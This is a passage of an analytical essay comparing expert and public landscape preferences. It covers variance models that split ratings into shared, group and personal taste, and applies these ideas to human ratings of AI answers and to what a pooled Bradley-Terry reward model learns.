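Noise in small panels cannot explain the whole difference between these results. If one panel's average had a reliability of 0.50 and the other's 0.90, a true correlation of 0.96 would still appear as about 0.64 (0.96 × √(0.50 × 0.90)). The range of scenes may explain more, because the Dennis photographs covered the town's full range of scenes. If the architects' slides were as similar to one another as the ten in the beetle-damage experiment, differences in taste would have affected the correlation much more.

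The kind of expert matters as well. Wellman and colleagues found no difference in how students, ordinary citizens, members of the Sierra Club (an environmental organization) and a timber company's foresters judged beetle damage. But art students' preferences differed from other students'. Tempesta and Vecchiato (2015), in *Testing the difference between experts' and lay people's landscape preferences*, point out that researchers have counted planners, foresters, architects and even students as experts, so a claim about "experts" may cover very different people.

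Landscape students are a weak test of whether experts and the public differ, because their training has only begun. Summit and Clements found that these students rated street trees much as liberal arts students did. Zheng, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of landscape on visual preference and fatigue recovery*, compared landscape majors with other students at a Chinese university and found a significant difference in liking for only one of eight scenes. Eight independent tests would produce at least one such difference by chance about a third of the time.

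### The same ranking for different reasons

The agreement in Dennis was close to the highest possible. If two raters typically correlated at 0.40, two panels of this size from a single population would produce averages that correlate at about 0.98. The professionals also worked from black-and-white prints while the residents had color, which would tend to lower the correlation. But the professionals had signed up for a course on aesthetic resources, so they may have cared more about scenery than their colleagues did. Palmer describes them as landscape architects and planners but says most had no training in design, so it is unclear what kind of expertise the comparison tested.

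Both groups also explained in their own words what made the best scenes good and the worst scenes bad. In comments on the worst scenes, residents cited development more often than professionals did (42% of comments versus 29%) and a lack of naturalness less often (9% versus 24%). Residents also referred more often to local character.

These different reasons can produce the same ranking, because the most developed scenes usually have the least nature. A resident who dislikes a parking lot because it is developed and a professional who dislikes it because it has no plants will put it in the same pile. But they might disagree about a handsome old street or a neglected patch of scrub.

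Palmer also fitted an equation to each group's ratings, using the areas and outlines of things such as trees, water and buildings. Each equation used ten measurements and explained 82% of the variation. The professionals' equation relied mostly on natural features, while the residents' was balanced between natural and built ones. This difference fits the comments but adds little evidence, because the two sets of averages were almost identical and small chance differences could decide which of several overlapping measurements went into each equation.

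### Adding buildings and birds to the Po Delta

Tempesta and Vecchiato edited photographs of the Po Delta, a protected wetland in northeastern Italy, to separate such features. In an online survey, 50 experts in landscape planning, management or research and 178 other people rated 63 images from 1 to 5, seeing each for eight seconds. The groups' averages differed significantly on 15 images, compared with about three expected by chance. The gap reached half a standard deviation, a moderate difference by the usual convention, on only seven images.

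Some of the images were copies of others with one thing added, so the change in rating shows the effect of that addition:

| Addition | Change in experts' mean | Change in lay people's mean |
|---|---|---|
| Modern building on farmland | −0.50 | −0.45 |
| Modern building by a fishing lagoon | +0.06 | −0.43 |
| Modern building by a river | −0.08 | −0.43 |
| Factory on farmland (largest effect) | −1.52 | −2.12 |
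| Seagulls in a salt marsh | +0.54 | +0.79 |
| Flamingos in a fishing lagoon (larger of two effects) | +0.72 | +0.61 |

Modern buildings near water lowered lay people's ratings but hardly affected the experts'. Tempesta and Vecchiato tested whether each group's change differed from zero, which doesn't show that the groups differ from each other. But judging from the significance levels they report, the gap of 0.49 points for the lagoon is much too large to be due to chance. Tempesta and Vecchiato suggest that experts think about the ecosystem while lay people respond to the view. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because the experts did mark down the same kind of building on farmland, where an ecologist would usually have less to protect than in a lagoon.

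Nationality could also explain part of the difference. Only 46% of the experts lived in Italy, compared with 93% of the lay people. An Italian who dislikes new buildings in the delta may be reacting to a local history that a visiting researcher doesn't know. The experts were also more often men and university graduates.

The groups disagreed more when they had no pictures. When asked how 16 things affect a landscape, they gave significantly different answers for 8. The largest gap was over "modern buildings", which experts rated −0.30 and lay people −1.15 on a scale from −2 to 2. Perhaps the phrase made some experts think of good architecture and lay people think of apartment blocks, a difference that is less likely with a photograph.

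Since an agency often relies on one or two specialists, Tempesta and Vecchiato also checked how well each expert matched the public. They counted how often an expert's rating fell within the margin of error around the lay average, and the typical expert's did so for only 11 of the 63 images. But most of the images were probably impossible to match. With 178 lay raters, the margin is about 0.15 points either side of the average, and experts could give only whole numbers, so a match is possible only when the average lies within 0.15 of a whole number. That should be true of about 30% of images, or 19 of the 63, and the best expert matched 18.

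Their other, more informative test uses a wider band around the lay average that contains half of the lay people's own ratings. The median expert fell inside this band for 46% of the images, so a single expert represented the public almost as well as a randomly chosen lay person would, though neither is a good substitute for an average.

### Official grades and public ratings in Wales

In LANDMAP, an official assessment of scenery in Wales, surveyors grade areas as low, moderate, high or outstanding. *An Exploratory Analysis of Expert and Nonexpert-Based Land-Scape Aesthetics Evaluations* (Chang Chien, Carver and Comber, 2021) compared the grades of 1,986 areas with 138,312 ratings from Scenic-Or-Not, a website where anyone can rate photographs of Britain from 1 to 10. The ratings covered 19,063 Welsh photographs and 1,716 of the areas.

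The researchers compared how experts and the public ranked 11 types of land. The two groups agreed closely on which types were most likely to be outstanding but differed greatly on the "high" grade. These differences come partly from the method. So many coastal waters are outstanding that they are less likely than hills to receive a "high" grade.

Scoring the grades from 0 (low) to 3 (outstanding) and averaging them avoids this problem. Across the 11 types, the experts' mean grades then correlate with the public's mean ratings at about 0.95. Seven of the types show where the agreement comes from:

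| Type of land | Experts' mean grade (0–3) | Public's mean rating (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal waters | 2.39 | 5.65 |
| Coastal land | 2.28 | 5.46 |
| Exposed upland or plateau | 1.65 | 5.11 |
| Upland valleys | 1.64 | 4.86 |
| Hills and lower plateau | 1.62 | 4.61 |
| Lowland valleys | 1.65 | 4.60 |
| Built land | 0.73 | 3.20 |

Experts and the public both rated the coast near the top and built land near the bottom. The experts gave four landscape types in between almost the same rating, while the public rated exposed uplands half a point higher than lowland valleys.

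Even the 0.95 is weak evidence that experts and the public agree about particular places. Land type accounts for only about a third of the variation in the public's ratings between areas, so most of the variation is among areas of the same type. The two groups could agree that coasts are more scenic than towns but disagree about individual valleys. Correlating the grades and ratings area by area would show how well they agree on particular areas.

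Both sources have weaknesses. Scenic-Or-Not has no information about who its raters are, and it uses one photograph per square kilometer. LANDMAP surveyors judge a whole area after visiting a few viewpoints.

### Three explanations for the differences

Experts may see more in a landscape than lay people do. Dupont, Antrop and Van Eetvelde (2015), in *Does landscape related expertise influence the visual perception of landscape photographs?*, recorded the eye movements of 21 landscape experts and 21 lay people as they looked at 74 photographs for ten seconds each. Experts' eyes came to rest in 33 places per photograph on average, compared with 31 for lay people, and the places were more spread out. Lay people spent 15.5% of the time looking at buildings, compared with 14.6% for experts. Dupont and colleagues conclude that the two groups probably don't see the same landscape, but differences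 this small hardly support that. The statistical tests also treat nearly 100,000 pauses of the eye as separate observations, although they came from only 42 people. Nobody rated the photographs, so the experiment can't show whether where people looked was related to what they liked.

Knowledge can change what people make of a scene even if they look at the same parts of it. When Wellman and colleagues told some viewers about the pine beetles, the amount of visible damage explained 84% of the variation in preferences among the ten slides. For viewers who didn't know, it explained 33%. To an uninformed viewer, dying red pines could look like autumn color. (Telling people about beetles also hints at what the researchers are interested in, which may have exaggerated the effect.)

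Another possibility is that experts apply standards they learned in training. The James Hutton Institute's *Issues of preference and judgement* cites the view that experts agree with one another because they learned the same way of thinking when they were students. The art students studied by Wellman and colleagues fit this explanation, but people who choose to study art may already have unusual tastes.

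Experts may instead be answering a different question from the public. A 1976 British project distinguished a preference, which is a personal liking, from a judgment, which measures something against a standard. The LANDMAP scale defines "outstanding" as of national or international importance and "moderate" as of local importance. A surveyor who loves a green valley might therefore grade it "moderate" because Wales has hundreds like it. A visitor to Scenic-Or-Not only rates how scenic a photograph looks.

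An experiment could separate these explanations by having both groups rate the same scenes twice, once for how much they like them and once for their quality. If the gap disappears when both groups answer the same question, it arose because they had been answering different ones. If it remains, the researchers could tell half of the lay raters what the experts had noticed, such as a disease or a rare habitat. If the informed raters then move toward the experts, the experts had probably noticed something the others missed. If a gap still remains, that would suggest learned standards or tastes that led people into the profession. Researchers would have to test students at the start and end of a course to tell those two apart.

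The landscape architects' predictions provide a small part of this evidence. Reading the students' comments made the architects much better at predicting the students' ratings, so at least some of their original error came from not knowing what the students cared about.

### Carlson's objection

The philosopher Allen Carlson thinks averaging the public's ratings is the wrong way to measure beauty, however reliable the average is. In passages from 1977 and 1984 that Palmer quotes, he objects to "the use of public preferences as the indicator of the aesthetic quality" of the environment. He would rely on environmental critics, who combine the knowledge of a naturalist or geologist with the sensitivity of an artist or art critic. Suppose most people prefer a tidy plantation to a bog because they don't know what lives in the bog. On Carlson's view, their ratings reflect their knowledge but don't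 settle which place has more aesthetic value.

Robert Ribe replied in 1982 that measuring public preferences can make decisions about land better informed and easier to defend. Palmer takes Ribe's central argument to be that, in a democracy, officials who manage a landscape should largely reflect their citizens' values. Wellman and colleagues likewise argue that national parks and forests belong to the public, so all citizens should have a say in how agencies manage them.

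Another reply to Carlson is that, in practice, experts often fall short of the critics he describes. Expert panels are usually small, and few landscape researchers have reported how consistent the panels' ratings are. According to the James Hutton Institute page, consultants who assess a project's visual impact often work for its developer and may overrate their own measures for reducing the harm. The page also cites Louise Arthur's 1977 argument that experts must demonstrate, not assume, a relationship between their standards and the public's.

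The democratic reply doesn't refute Carlson's claim about beauty. A forest agency could agree that the public undervalues bogs and still think the public should decide what happens to them. It could also try to inform people before asking for their views. But agreement among critics isn't enough to support Carlson's position, because shared training could also produce it. The position would be more convincing if people with different backgrounds came to share the critics' judgments after learning about the land.

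In Dennis, the dispute would have made little practical difference because both groups ranked the scenes almost identically. It would matter more for a new building beside a lagoon in the Po Delta.

### Specialists and crowds as judges of AI answers

How to compare expert and public ratings of AI answers depends first on whether anyone can check which answer is right. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. One answer correctly warns of a dangerous interaction, and the other confidently says there is none. A pharmacist's choice is evidence about which answer is correct, and clinical research can confirm it. If most of the public prefers the second answer, they are mistaken.

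A larger crowd helps only if its members are right more often than not. If 25 independent raters are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 85% of the time, more often than a single specialist who is right 80% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, adding raters makes a wrong majority more likely. Specialists are therefore most valuable where ordinary people tend to make the same mistake, such as trusting a fluent but false explanation. A job title is only indirect evidence that someone can spot such mistakes, but a developer can measure that skill by including some questions with known answers.

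No such test exists for whether a reply to a grieving person should mention faith. A grief counselor may know which replies tend to help people, and researchers can check that. The rest of the counselor's preference may only reflect professional habit, just as the Swedish landscape-architecture students' preference for half-open land may have come from their courses.

Many requests involve both facts and values. When a patient asks whether to have another round of treatment, a doctor can judge whether an answer states the likely benefits and side effects correctly, but whether a few more months of life are worth the side effects depends on what the patient values. Asking raters only which answer is "better" mixes these two judgments. A developer could instead ask specialists which answers are accurate, then ask a broad panel which of those they would rather receive.

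Experts' ratings still reflect personal taste, even on technical subjects. In Hwang and colleagues' study, computer-science experts often disagreed about the two best systems, partly because they cared about different qualities. A developer who relied on one of these experts would be training a model partly on that person's priorities.

The landscape experiments suggest a way to find out why specialists and a crowd disagree. Both groups would judge the same pairs of answers, and some of the crowd would also see a note listing each answer's factual errors. If the note brought their choices into line with the specialists', the disagreement came mostly from errors the crowd had missed. The specialists could also predict the crowd's choices before and after reading some of the crowd's reasons, as the landscape architects did with the students.

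Simple pooling ignores these distinctions. If nine ordinary raters and one pharmacist compare the two answers about medicines, the pharmacist's rating makes up only a tenth of the average, on a question that perhaps only the pharmacist can answer. Giving the pharmacist more weight on that question is reasonable, but doing the same when rating the reply's tone would let one profession's taste override everyone else's.

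## Dividing disagreement into shared, group and personal taste

When a pharmacist and a member of the public prefer different answers, the cause may be professional training, one person's priorities or a careless click. Comparing the two groups' average ratings won't show which. With the right kinds of ratings, researchers can find out by splitting each rating into parts and measuring how much each part varies.

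### The parts of a rating

Suppose that person p, who belongs to group g, rates item i. The model is

y = μ + a_i + b_p + c_gi + d_pi + e

Here μ is the grand mean, the average of all the ratings. The item effect a_i is shared taste, or how far above or below the grand mean people in general rate the item. The rater effect b_p is how generously this person rates everything. The group-by-item effect c_gi is group taste, an extra liking or dislike for the item that only members of the group share. The rater-by-item effect d_pi is personal taste. The error e is whatever would change if the same person rated the same item again.

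For example, suppose an islander named Ingrid rates a heath 5.5 out of 10, and the grand mean is 5.0. People generally like this heath (+1.0), but Ingrid rates strictly (−0.5). Islanders are fond of heaths (+0.6), but Ingrid dislikes this one because she once got lost on it (−0.8). She also answered on a sunny afternoon, which raised her rating slightly (+0.2).

Researchers estimate the variance of each of these effects over many people and items, because the effects can't be separated in a single rating. A large variance for shared taste, for instance, means that the items differ a lot in general appeal.

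If each person rates each item only once, a researcher can estimate only the sum of the variances from personal taste and error. A second rating by the same person lets the researcher separate them, because it reflects the same personal taste but a new error.

### A worked example

Suppose the variances are 0.5 for shared taste, 0.1 for group taste, 0.2 for personal taste and 0.2 for error, for a total of 1. The rater effect is left out because how high a person rates overall doesn't affect correlations. The correlation between two people's ratings is the variance of the parts they have in common divided by the total variance.

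| Comparison | Parts in common | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A person and their own repeat ratings | Shared, group, personal | 0.8 / 1 = 0.80 |
| Two people in one group | Shared, group | 0.6 / 1 = 0.60 |
| Two people in different groups | Shared | 0.5 / 1 = 0.50 |
| The averages of two large groups | Shared | 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83 |

The last row has a smaller divisor because personal taste and error cancel when many people's ratings are averaged. Each group's average has a variance of 0.6, of which 0.5 is shared by both groups.

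A researcher can also work backward from the correlations. The correlation between people in different groups gives shared taste (0.5). The correlation between people in the same group, minus shared taste, gives group taste (0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1). The correlation between a person's repeated ratings, minus the correlation within a group, gives personal taste (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2), and the remaining 0.2 is error.

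### Why cultures can agree when people do not

The 0.83 in this example is close to the 0.84 that Kaplan and Herbert found between American and Australian students' averages. But this correlation depends only on shared and group taste, so very different populations can produce the same value. Below, population A is the worked example, and population B has the same amount of error but much more personal taste.

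| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Group taste | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Personal taste | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Correlation between group averages | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Correlation between two people in one group | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Correlation between two people in different groups | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In both populations, group taste makes up a sixth of what the members of a group have in common, so the two cultures' averages agree equally well in each. In population B, though, even people from the same culture agree very little. A high correlation between cultures' averages can occur alongside weak agreement between individuals, so a study that reports only the correlation doesn't show how much individuals agree.

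### Hönekopp's beholder index

In 2006, the psychologist Johannes Hönekopp proposed a single number for how far beauty is "in the eye of the beholder". The beholder index compares personal with shared taste:

b₁ = personal / (personal + shared)

A value above 0.5 means that personal taste contributes more than shared taste. The index leaves out the rater effect, on the assumption that some people simply use higher numbers. A second version, b₂, counts the rater effect as personal taste, on the assumption that people who give higher ratings actually see more beauty. Both versions exclude error. Hönekopp found that personal and shared taste contributed about equally to ratings of faces.

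Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied the index to abstract art. They asked 95 women in Vienna, mostly psychology students, to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces from 1 to 7, and to do it again a week later. About half of the women rated according to their own taste, with these results:

| Share of total variance | Abstract art | Faces |
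|---|---|---|
| Shared taste | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Personal taste | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Rater effect | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |
| b₁ | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| b₂ | 0.79 | 0.44 |

(Differences between the two sessions account for the remaining 2% or so.)

Leder and colleagues report that personal taste accounts for about 75% of taste in art and 40% in faces. These percentages exclude error. As a share of all the variation in the ratings, personal taste accounts for 46.5% for art and 25.7% for faces.

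The average ratings of the paintings were reliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.92, although the ratings from a pair of women typically correlated at only about 0.2.

Like a correlation, the index depends on how much the items differ, so Leder and colleagues used pilot ratings to choose paintings and faces that varied widely in appeal. If the variance in the faces' general appeal had been half as large, b₁ would have risen from 0.36 to 0.53, and the same women would have seemed to judge faces mostly by personal taste.

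The other women rated the pictures as they thought people in general would. This lowered b₁ to 0.27 for faces and 0.68 for art. For faces, the average guess about other people's taste correlated at 0.98 with the average of the women's own tastes. For art, the correlation was 0.64, which is too low to be explained by noise because both averages were reliable. The women seem to have known what others find attractive in a face but not in an abstract painting. Asking raters to set their own taste aside may therefore work only where they know what other people like.

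### Landscapes, buildings and voices

Landscapes come somewhere between faces and art. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*, measured preferences for five kinds of images. They correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's, then took the mean of those correlations. Bruder, Frieler and Larrouy-Maestri (2024), in *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, recalculated the results from the published data:

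| Images | Mean correlation with everyone else's average |
|---|---|
| Faces | 0.85 |
| Natural landscapes | 0.60 |
| Interior architecture | 0.40 |
| Exterior architecture | 0.38 |
| Artworks | 0.31 |

People were about equally consistent with themselves for all five kinds of image, so careless ratings of buildings and art cannot explain the gaps in agreement. In a second experiment, the same people rated both landscapes and building exteriors, and again agreed more about landscapes. According to the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics' *Beautiful nature* (2018), agreement was also highest for faces, followed by landscapes, when people had to press keys rapidly to keep their favorite images on the screen.

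If the panel is large, squaring one person's correlation with the average gives the correlation between two people, about 0.36 for landscapes. Chamberlain (2022), in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics*, reports that agreement between observers in the same study was 66% for faces, 29% for landscapes, 12% for architecture and 8% for art. So even for landscapes, where shared taste is comparatively strong, most of the variation in one person's ratings comes from personal taste and error.

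Vessel and colleagues suggest that people agree more about faces and landscapes than about buildings and paintings because natural things matter to everyone's behavior in similar ways. Later results fit this only partly. In *On the beauty of vases*, people's ratings correlated at 0.64 with everyone else's average, slightly higher than for Vessel and colleagues' landscapes, although vases are man-made. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, films of landscapes produced lower correlations than photographs, from 0.39 to 0.54 depending on the group and session. Correlations for films of dance ranged from 0.31 to 0.43.

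Bruder and colleagues used singing voices to test whether naturalness produces agreement. They recorded 22 trained singers performing the same material as a lullaby, a pop song and an opera aria, and asked 62 people how much they liked each recording. Listeners' tastes were highly individual in every style. They agreed about as much on opera as on lullabies, and less on pop, whereas agreement should have been highest for lullabies and lowest for opera if naturalness produced it.

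The range of the items' mean ratings may explain some of these results better than whether the items are natural, since the vases' means ran from 15 to 71. Vessel and colleagues provide good evidence that people agreed more about the landscapes in their study than about the buildings, but this doesn't show that people agree more about natural things in general.

### Art historians and psychology students

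If training teaches people a common standard, experts should agree more with one another than lay people do. *Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 50 art-history students and 50 psychology students in Vienna. The students rated three abstract artworks, by Wassily Kandinsky, Joan Miró and Fritz Winter, on 14 scales, then again at least two days later.

Across all the students, b₁ was 0.86 for liking and 0.97 for interest, so both depended mostly on personal taste. It was much lower for whether an artwork seemed warm or cold (0.34), happy or sad (0.41), and heavy or light (0.43), so the students evidently agreed more about these qualities than about whether they liked the work. The art historians agreed more than the psychologists about liking (b₁ was 0.81 against 0.91) but less about whether a work seemed active or passive (0.94 against 0.61).

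The main weakness is that three artworks are too few to give a precise estimate of how much paintings in general vary in appeal. Under the usual assumptions, a 95% interval for a variance estimated from three values runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. A replication with 50 new lay participants found nearly the same index for liking (0.85), but it used the same three artworks. Specker and colleagues advise against relying on exact values because the happy–sad index fell from 0.41 to 0.21 in the replication.

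### What the 19% figure includes

Brielmann and Pelli report that shared taste contributed 19% of the variance in beauty ratings and personal taste 58%, with the other 23% unrepeatable. By this measure, personal taste is about three times as important as shared taste, but these percentages are not comparable with the beholder index.

Brielmann and Pelli squared the correlations before dividing up the variance. They got averages of 0.19 between two people and 0.77 between one person's repeated ratings, and counted the difference of 0.58 as personal taste. In the variance model, however, the correlation itself is the share of variance that two people have in common. Squaring it gives how well one person's ratings predict another's, which is lower because the first person's ratings also contain their own taste and error.

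In the worked example, the true shares within one group are 60% for taste that everyone in the group has in common, 20% for personal taste and 20% for error. Squaring the correlations first would give 36%, 28% and 36%.

Brielmann and Pelli's correlations are 0.40 between people and about 0.88 between repeats. Used without squaring, they give 40% shared taste, 48% personal taste and 12% error. The beholder index is then 0.48/0.88, or about 0.55, so personal taste is only slightly more important than shared taste. This estimate is rough because the repeats came from a smaller, separate group.

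Expressing all these results as a correlation between two people makes them easier to compare:

| Study and items | Reported figure | What the figure measures | Typical correlation between two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leder and colleagues, abstract art | 0.74 | Personal taste as a share of personal and shared taste | About 0.2 |
| Leder and colleagues, faces | 0.36 | The same | About 0.5 |
| Vessel and colleagues, landscapes | 0.60 | One person's correlation with the others' average | 0.3 to 0.4 |
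| Brielmann and Pelli, varied photographs | 19% | Squared correlation between two people | 0.40 |

### Equal averages with unequal disagreement

A variance describes a whole set of items, and people may disagree much more about some of them than others. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, looked for extreme cases. They asked people online to submit pictures whose beauty others would or would not dispute, and had 25 people rate each collection from 1 to 7. They then chose two sets of four pictures with mean ratings between 3.5 and 4:

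| Disputed picture | Mean | Standard deviation | Undisputed picture | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull terrier | 3.5 | 2.1 | Bookshop | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Tacos | 3.9 | 2.1 | Reeds | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Abstract art | 3.5 | 2.2 | Farm | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Coral reef | 3.6 | 2.0 | House | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Ratings of the undisputed pictures clustered around the middle of the scale. Ratings of the disputed ones peaked at both low and high numbers, so few people gave a rating near the mean. A curve with two peaks fitted the ratings of the bull terrier, the tacos and the abstract art better than a curve with one peak, and the two curves fitted the ratings of the coral reef equally well.

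Picking the most extreme of about 360 pictures using 25 ratings each will exaggerate the contrast. When a new sample rated the eight pictures, ratings of the disputed set still varied more, but the ratio of the standard deviations fell from 1.5 to about 1.2.

Pombo and colleagues also found that people could not estimate the spread of their own ratings. About 50 participants rated the pictures, then estimated the mean and standard deviation of their ratings of each set of four. Their estimates of the mean correlated with the true values at 0.74 and 0.64, but their estimates of the standard deviation correlated at only 0.18 and 0.09, which could easily be chance. Part of the problem was the statistic itself, since only 10% of participants could pick out a correct statement about standard deviation and variance, and participants were also poor at estimating the spread of plain numbers.

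The participants did not estimate how much other people would disagree, so the experiment can't show whether raters know which pictures are divisive. If a researcher reports only mean ratings, readers can't tell whether people disagreed more about the bull terrier or the bookshop.

Two peaks also don't prove that there are two groups. The people who love the bull terrier may have nothing else in common. To find group taste, a researcher would have to see the same people siding together on many pictures.

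### Twins and the sources of personal taste

*Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) used ratings from Australian twins to study where individual differences come from. The main sample had 1,547 twins, and the researchers checked the results in a second sample of 1,231. Differences between individuals accounted for 69% of the variance in ratings of abstract images, 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. These percentages include differences in how generously people rated overall. The researchers excluded anyone whose repeat ratings correlated below 0.5.

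Averaged over the three kinds of images, ratings correlated at 0.64 for identical twins, 0.60 for fraternal twins and 0.54 for unrelated pairs. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so doubling the gap between their correlations gives a rough genetic contribution of 0.08 to which pictures people prefer. Subtracting that from the 0.10 gap between identical twins and unrelated pairs leaves about 0.02 for growing up in the same family. Neither genes nor family upbringing therefore explains much of the difference in which pictures people like.

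Genes mattered more for two general traits, explaining 26–41% of the variation in how closely people's tastes matched the average and in how highly they rated pictures overall. The exception was how closely people's tastes in abstract images matched the average, where the researchers found an effect of shared environment but not of genes. These figures don't measure how much of a person's taste is inherited, because two people can both be far from the average and still disagree completely with each other.

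In *"Taste typicality" is a foundational and multi-modal dimension of ordinary aesthetic experience*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2022) found that people with typical taste in pictures also tend to have typical taste in everyday sounds, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.33 in two samples of 100. They concluded that closeness to the average is the main way people's tastes differ. Bignardi and colleagues instead found that people differed most in how highly they rated everything. The findings probably conflict because Chen and colleagues first put every person's ratings on the same scale, which removed differences in overall level before the analysis.

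### Group taste hidden in the other parts

Most of these samples come from a single country each. Leder and Specker and their colleagues studied students in Vienna; Brielmann and Pelli, like Pombo and colleagues, studied Americans; and Bignardi and colleagues studied Australians. None of them estimated national taste separately, so any effect it has must be included in one of the other parts.

Where it appears depends on who takes part. If the researcher in the worked example doesn't record which group people belong to, the same tastes will give different results:

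| Sample | Apparent shared taste | Apparent personal taste | b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group only | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Two groups in equal numbers | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Many groups in equal numbers | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 |

In a sample from one country, national taste looks like taste shared by all humans, and the tastes of regions, religions, professions or generations within the country look personal. An estimate of personal taste from Vienna may therefore include group taste, and the estimate of shared taste may be too high for the world as a whole.

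In Brielmann and Pelli's data, men's and women's average ratings correlated at 0.94. Both averages had a reliability of about 0.98, so the correlation would have been about 0.96 without sampling noise. Group taste by gender would then be about 4% of the taste that people of the same gender share, or less than 2% of the total variance. Gender therefore explains very little of what looks like personal taste in these ratings, although women rated 12 of the 14 pictures of nude couples more than a point higher than men did.

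Specker and colleagues' results allow a similar check for differences between professions. If art historians and psychologists had strong but different group tastes, pooling them should raise the beholder index above its value in either group. The pooled index was not higher than both separate indices on any of the 14 scales for whole artworks. The two professions seem to have had little group taste, at least about the three paintings they rated.

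A search for patterns in the ratings can easily miss group taste. Chen and colleagues looked for the patterns that best reproduce everyone's ratings of the images. The strongest explained 46% of the variance and the next only 5%. This doesn't rule out significant groups, because if 100 people came equally from the two groups in the worked example, the pattern separating them would also explain only about 5%.

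### Dividing up ratings of AI output

The closest equivalent for AI output is an analysis in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026). People read pairs of stories, one by a model that reasons before it answers and one by a base model, and chose between them. The researchers fitted

log-odds of choosing the reasoning model's story = β₀ + u_i + v_a

where β₀ is the overall preference, u_i is the effect of the pair of stories and v_a the effect of the reader. They fitted it separately for 18 combinations of model and question. Readers varied more than pairs in 12 of the 18, and in six the estimated variance between pairs was zero. For overall preference, two votes on the same pair correlated at only 0.03.

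The researchers conclude that who reads a pair matters more than which pair it is. That is a fair description, but the readers could still have shared some taste. If every reader had preferred the reasoning model in every pair, they would have agreed completely, yet the variance between pairs would have been zero because β₀ would have absorbed their agreement.

The reader effect also means something different from the rater effect in the landscape model. A tendency to rate everything highly can't affect a forced choice, so a large v_a means that a reader keeps favoring one model's stories, which is a matter of taste. The equation has no term for the reader's culture, so this taste could be personal or belong to a group. It also has no term for one reader's liking for a particular story, so that liking can't be separated from error.

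Other ratings of text show far more agreement. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and their ratings correlated at 0.967 on average. They agreed with one another more than most people in the beauty studies agreed with themselves. Agreement this high would require responses that differed greatly in quality, a strict scoring rule or raters who influenced one another.

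*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) falls in between. Trained raters scored language learners' responses for appropriateness. The variance was 0.871 for differences between responses, 0.145 for raters' overall strictness, and 0.391 for personal judgment and error together. Two raters' scores would correlate at 0.871/(0.871 + 0.391), or 0.69. The responses came from humans, but a developer who asks raters to score AI answers against a standard might expect a similar pattern.

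The type of judgment probably explains part of this range. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that people mostly agreed about directly visible traits, such as how masculine a face looked, while individual differences dominated judgments of trustworthiness. Yes-or-no answers and a more diverse set of faces both increased the shared part of judgments. Choosing the deeper of two stories is more like judging trustworthiness, and both stories may be good, so individual taste may play a larger role.

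None of these analyses separates all four parts of the variance. That would require people from several cultures to judge the same AI responses, and at least some of them to judge the responses twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected repeat choices, but from only ten people, too few to estimate how much personal taste varies in even one population.

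## What one reward model learns from divided raters

Most developers pool all raters' choices and fit a single Bradley-Terry reward model, so each answer's score combines shared taste, group taste, personal taste and error. This does little harm when raters largely agree, but when they are divided, the score follows a voting rule that developers may not know they have chosen.

### Four assumptions behind a single score

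Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that treats reward learning as a form of voting. They describe the usual view of raters as interchangeable people whose conflicting choices are noisy observations of one truth. Spelled out, a single Bradley-Terry reward assumes that:

- each item has one score that holds for everybody;
- raters disagree only because of random error;
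- raters are exchangeable, so it doesn't matter who judged which pair;
- a choice between two items doesn't depend on what other options exist.

A single score per item describes average opinion well when the scenes vary widely. In the town of Dennis, residents and federal professionals ranked the local landscapes almost identically. A single score works less well for scenes tied to a dispute or a special interest, such as Australian pine plantations or modern buildings beside a lagoon in the Po Delta. When Hägerhäll and colleagues fitted separate scores for each population, the Swedish and indigenous groups' scores for the same nine pictures followed different patterns.

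Treating disagreement as random error fits the evidence much less well. In Brielmann and Pelli's ratings of photographs, random error made up only about a fifth of the differences between individual ratings and shared taste. Personal taste also outweighed error for abstract art and, by a smaller margin, for faces.

Whether one group of raters can replace another depends on the question. Men and women gave those photographs nearly the same average ratings. But supporters of timber production and supporters of owl protection disagreed so much about how acceptable logging was that replacing one group with the other would change the scores.

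The landscape studies hardly test whether a scene's appeal depends on what people see beside it. Wellman and colleagues found that paired choices and individual ratings of the same slides gave about equally good scales, but this is only indirect evidence that appeal doesn't depend heavily on the comparison.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose that developers compare every pair of items equally often, have unlimited data, and let each item take any score. Let p_ij be the share of raters who choose item i over item j, and let σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so the Bradley-Terry model predicts a share of σ(r_i − r_j). Fitting the model means minimizing this loss, summed over all pairs:

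L = −Σ [p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + p_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)]

The slope of the loss with respect to one item's score r_i is

Σ_j [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij]

At the best fit, this slope must be zero for every item, since otherwise a small change in the score would improve the fit. Therefore

Σ_j σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_j p_ij

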